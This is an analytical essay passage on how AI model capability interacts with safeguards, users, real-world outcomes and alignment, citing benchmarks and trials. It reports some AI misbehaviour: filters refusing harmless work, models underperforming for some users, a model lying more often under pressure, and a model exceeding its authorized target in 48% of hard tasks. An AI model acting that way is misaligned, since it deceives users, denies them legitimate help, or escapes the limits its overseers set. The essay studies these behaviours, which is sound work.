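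The safeguards are designed to separate harmful ends from harmless ones by the form of the request. Fable will look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, because attackers search those more often than defenders do. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program and that its filters block some harmless work. Fable may therefore be less capable for a museum repairing old software whose source code is lost than for a bank that has kept its source code.

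Safeguards can also affect scores on work that has little to do with weapons or hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Both have the same weights, so the safeguards probably explain much of the gap, although it is only about twice the expected standard error of the difference. In the test of office tasks, 11 of Fable's 324 attempts were handed to Opus 4.8 after a refusal, and safeguards stopped another four altogether.

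### Who is asking, and for whom

Anthropic announces these limits, but performance can also vary with the user or the cause in undisclosed ways. Researchers can check for this by giving a model the same task many times and changing only who will benefit. By Harding and Sharadin's test, a client's country is irrelevant to whether code is secure, so changing the country should not affect the code's quality.

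In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that it had run such an experiment on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 50 coding tasks and about 30,000 prompts. When the prompts contained no political detail, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompts said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that anyone had planned it. The firm tried more than a hundred combinations of details, so the largest differences are probably exaggerated by chance.

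*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether models respond differently to different users by putting short invented biographies before questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated person who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The model is now several generations old, so the result shows that such differences can occur but not how large they are today.

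Other effects of this kind have disappeared when tested. For example, many users believed that chatbots give better answers when promised a tip. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tried promises of money and threats on two sets of difficult exam questions, and found no significant effect on overall scores. Scores on some individual questions did change a lot, in both directions. Anyone who tries a few prompts and remembers the striking cases will therefore tend to find an effect of tipping, and could just as easily find one of nationality.

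Differences between languages are less controversial. Anthropic says that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on an exam in 42 languages, from French to Yoruba. A model would have the same average if it scored 96% in forty languages and 54% in the other two. The average would then be a poor guide to what the model can do for someone who speaks one of those two.

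### From good answers to results

A model that gives everyone the same answers will still help some people more than others, just as Sen argues that the same income does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in 2026, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the other could use only the internet. Both groups tried to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

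These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the models might have nearly doubled the success rate. With groups of this size, the trial had a four in five chance of finding a significant difference only if AI help raised the rate from 6.6% to at least about 22%. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was significant either.

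The trial does count against the inference that good answers turn directly into good laboratory work. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) had found that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. If the inference held, a group with access to models of that generation should have done far better than a group without. A novice also has to know what to ask, notice when something has gone wrong, and have steady hands.

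The result is much weaker evidence about newer models, which may give clearer instructions, or work from photographs of an experiment and catch mistakes that a novice would miss. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it is somewhat uncertain about its judgments in this area. The trial doesn't refute this judgment, because it tested a different model with somewhat different people. A new trial with current models would be much better evidence than either the old trial or a higher benchmark score.

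Experts can also have trouble converting an AI system's capability into results. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. METR suspects that the staff overestimated the effect. But even if the staff were right, a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

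### Capability and alignment

So far we have treated the model's skill as separate from its willingness to use that skill. Researchers make a similar distinction between capability and alignment, which is roughly whether a system does what people want or ought to want. If the distinction is clear, an evaluator can measure capability and leave questions about values to someone else.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that many safety benchmarks don't separate safety from general capability. In *Safetywashing*, they compared a large group of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score, the first principal component of the models' results on standard benchmarks. Many safety scores rose closely with general capability, including those on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Others didn't, and on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, results got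 worse from a safety point of view as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues worried that a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

A correlation across models doesn't show that truthfulness is a capability, since different traits can correlate. But TruthfulQA clearly depends on knowledge, because even an honest model will repeat a common misconception if it shares it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) separates honesty from knowledge. It first records a model's answer without pressure, then pressures the model to say something else. A model counts as dishonest only if it contradicts its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

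Suppose model P has the right answer to 80% of questions and gives it in 90% of those cases, while model Q has the right answer to 95% and gives it in 70% of those cases. If all their other answers are false, P answers 72% of questions correctly and Q 66.5%, so P is the better adviser. An owner who wants propaganda would prefer Q, because it has more knowledge to draw on and more often gives a false answer when it has the right one.

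Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 are consistent with this. The model is more capable than its predecessors on most tests, but under pressure it is less honest than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to lie when it assesses the likely harm as small. It declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

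Following instructions is also partly a skill, because a model has to work out what the user means, and partly a matter of doing only what the user asked. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is correct and helpful. As Fable 5.1 put more effort into each problem, it met the requirements for correct code more often, but its total score peaked at medium effort and then fell. It had started adding unrequested comments and documentation. Telling it to be brief helped. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, it could do the task as set, and the lower score partly measured its habit of adding more than was asked.

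OpenAI describes a similar test in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. When given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as better alignment and credits improvements in understanding what users intend, which is a skill. A security firm with a strict contract needs a model that stays within the authorized target, but a burglar would consider the same behavior a defect.

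Both properties therefore include a capability we can measure, which is having the right answer in one case and understanding the instruction in the other. The rest is a disposition, which we can also measure without deciding whether it is good, as MASK does by comparing a model's answers with each other. But a score that adds the capability and the disposition together favours people who want both.

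### Money, or a skilled employee

Obedience is special among these dispositions because it makes a model's other abilities available to the user. If a model did whatever its user asked, equally well for everyone, its capability would be much more like money, a resource that serves almost any end. Many people would consider the model more dangerous for that reason. Safeguards that stop a model from helping a burglar, for example, make its capability a less generic resource.

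For most customers, a capable model is more like a skilled employee than a bank balance. An accountant's training is useful to a charity, a brewery and a drug dealer, but she may refuse to work for the dealer, do worse in her second language, and achieve little for a client who never sends her the receipts. Her skill is general, as the general factor in benchmark scores suggests a model's is too, but the terms on which she offers it vary from client to client.

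Whether a model's capability serves every end equally depends on who is using it. Anthropic can run Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, choose the harness and pay experts to use the results, so it can use the model's abilities for nearly any end they suit. A Fable customer uses the same weights, but safeguards prevent her from using them for some ends. Someone who downloads a model's weights is in between, because she can retrain the model to stop refusing, but retraining it won't teach her how to work in a laboratory.
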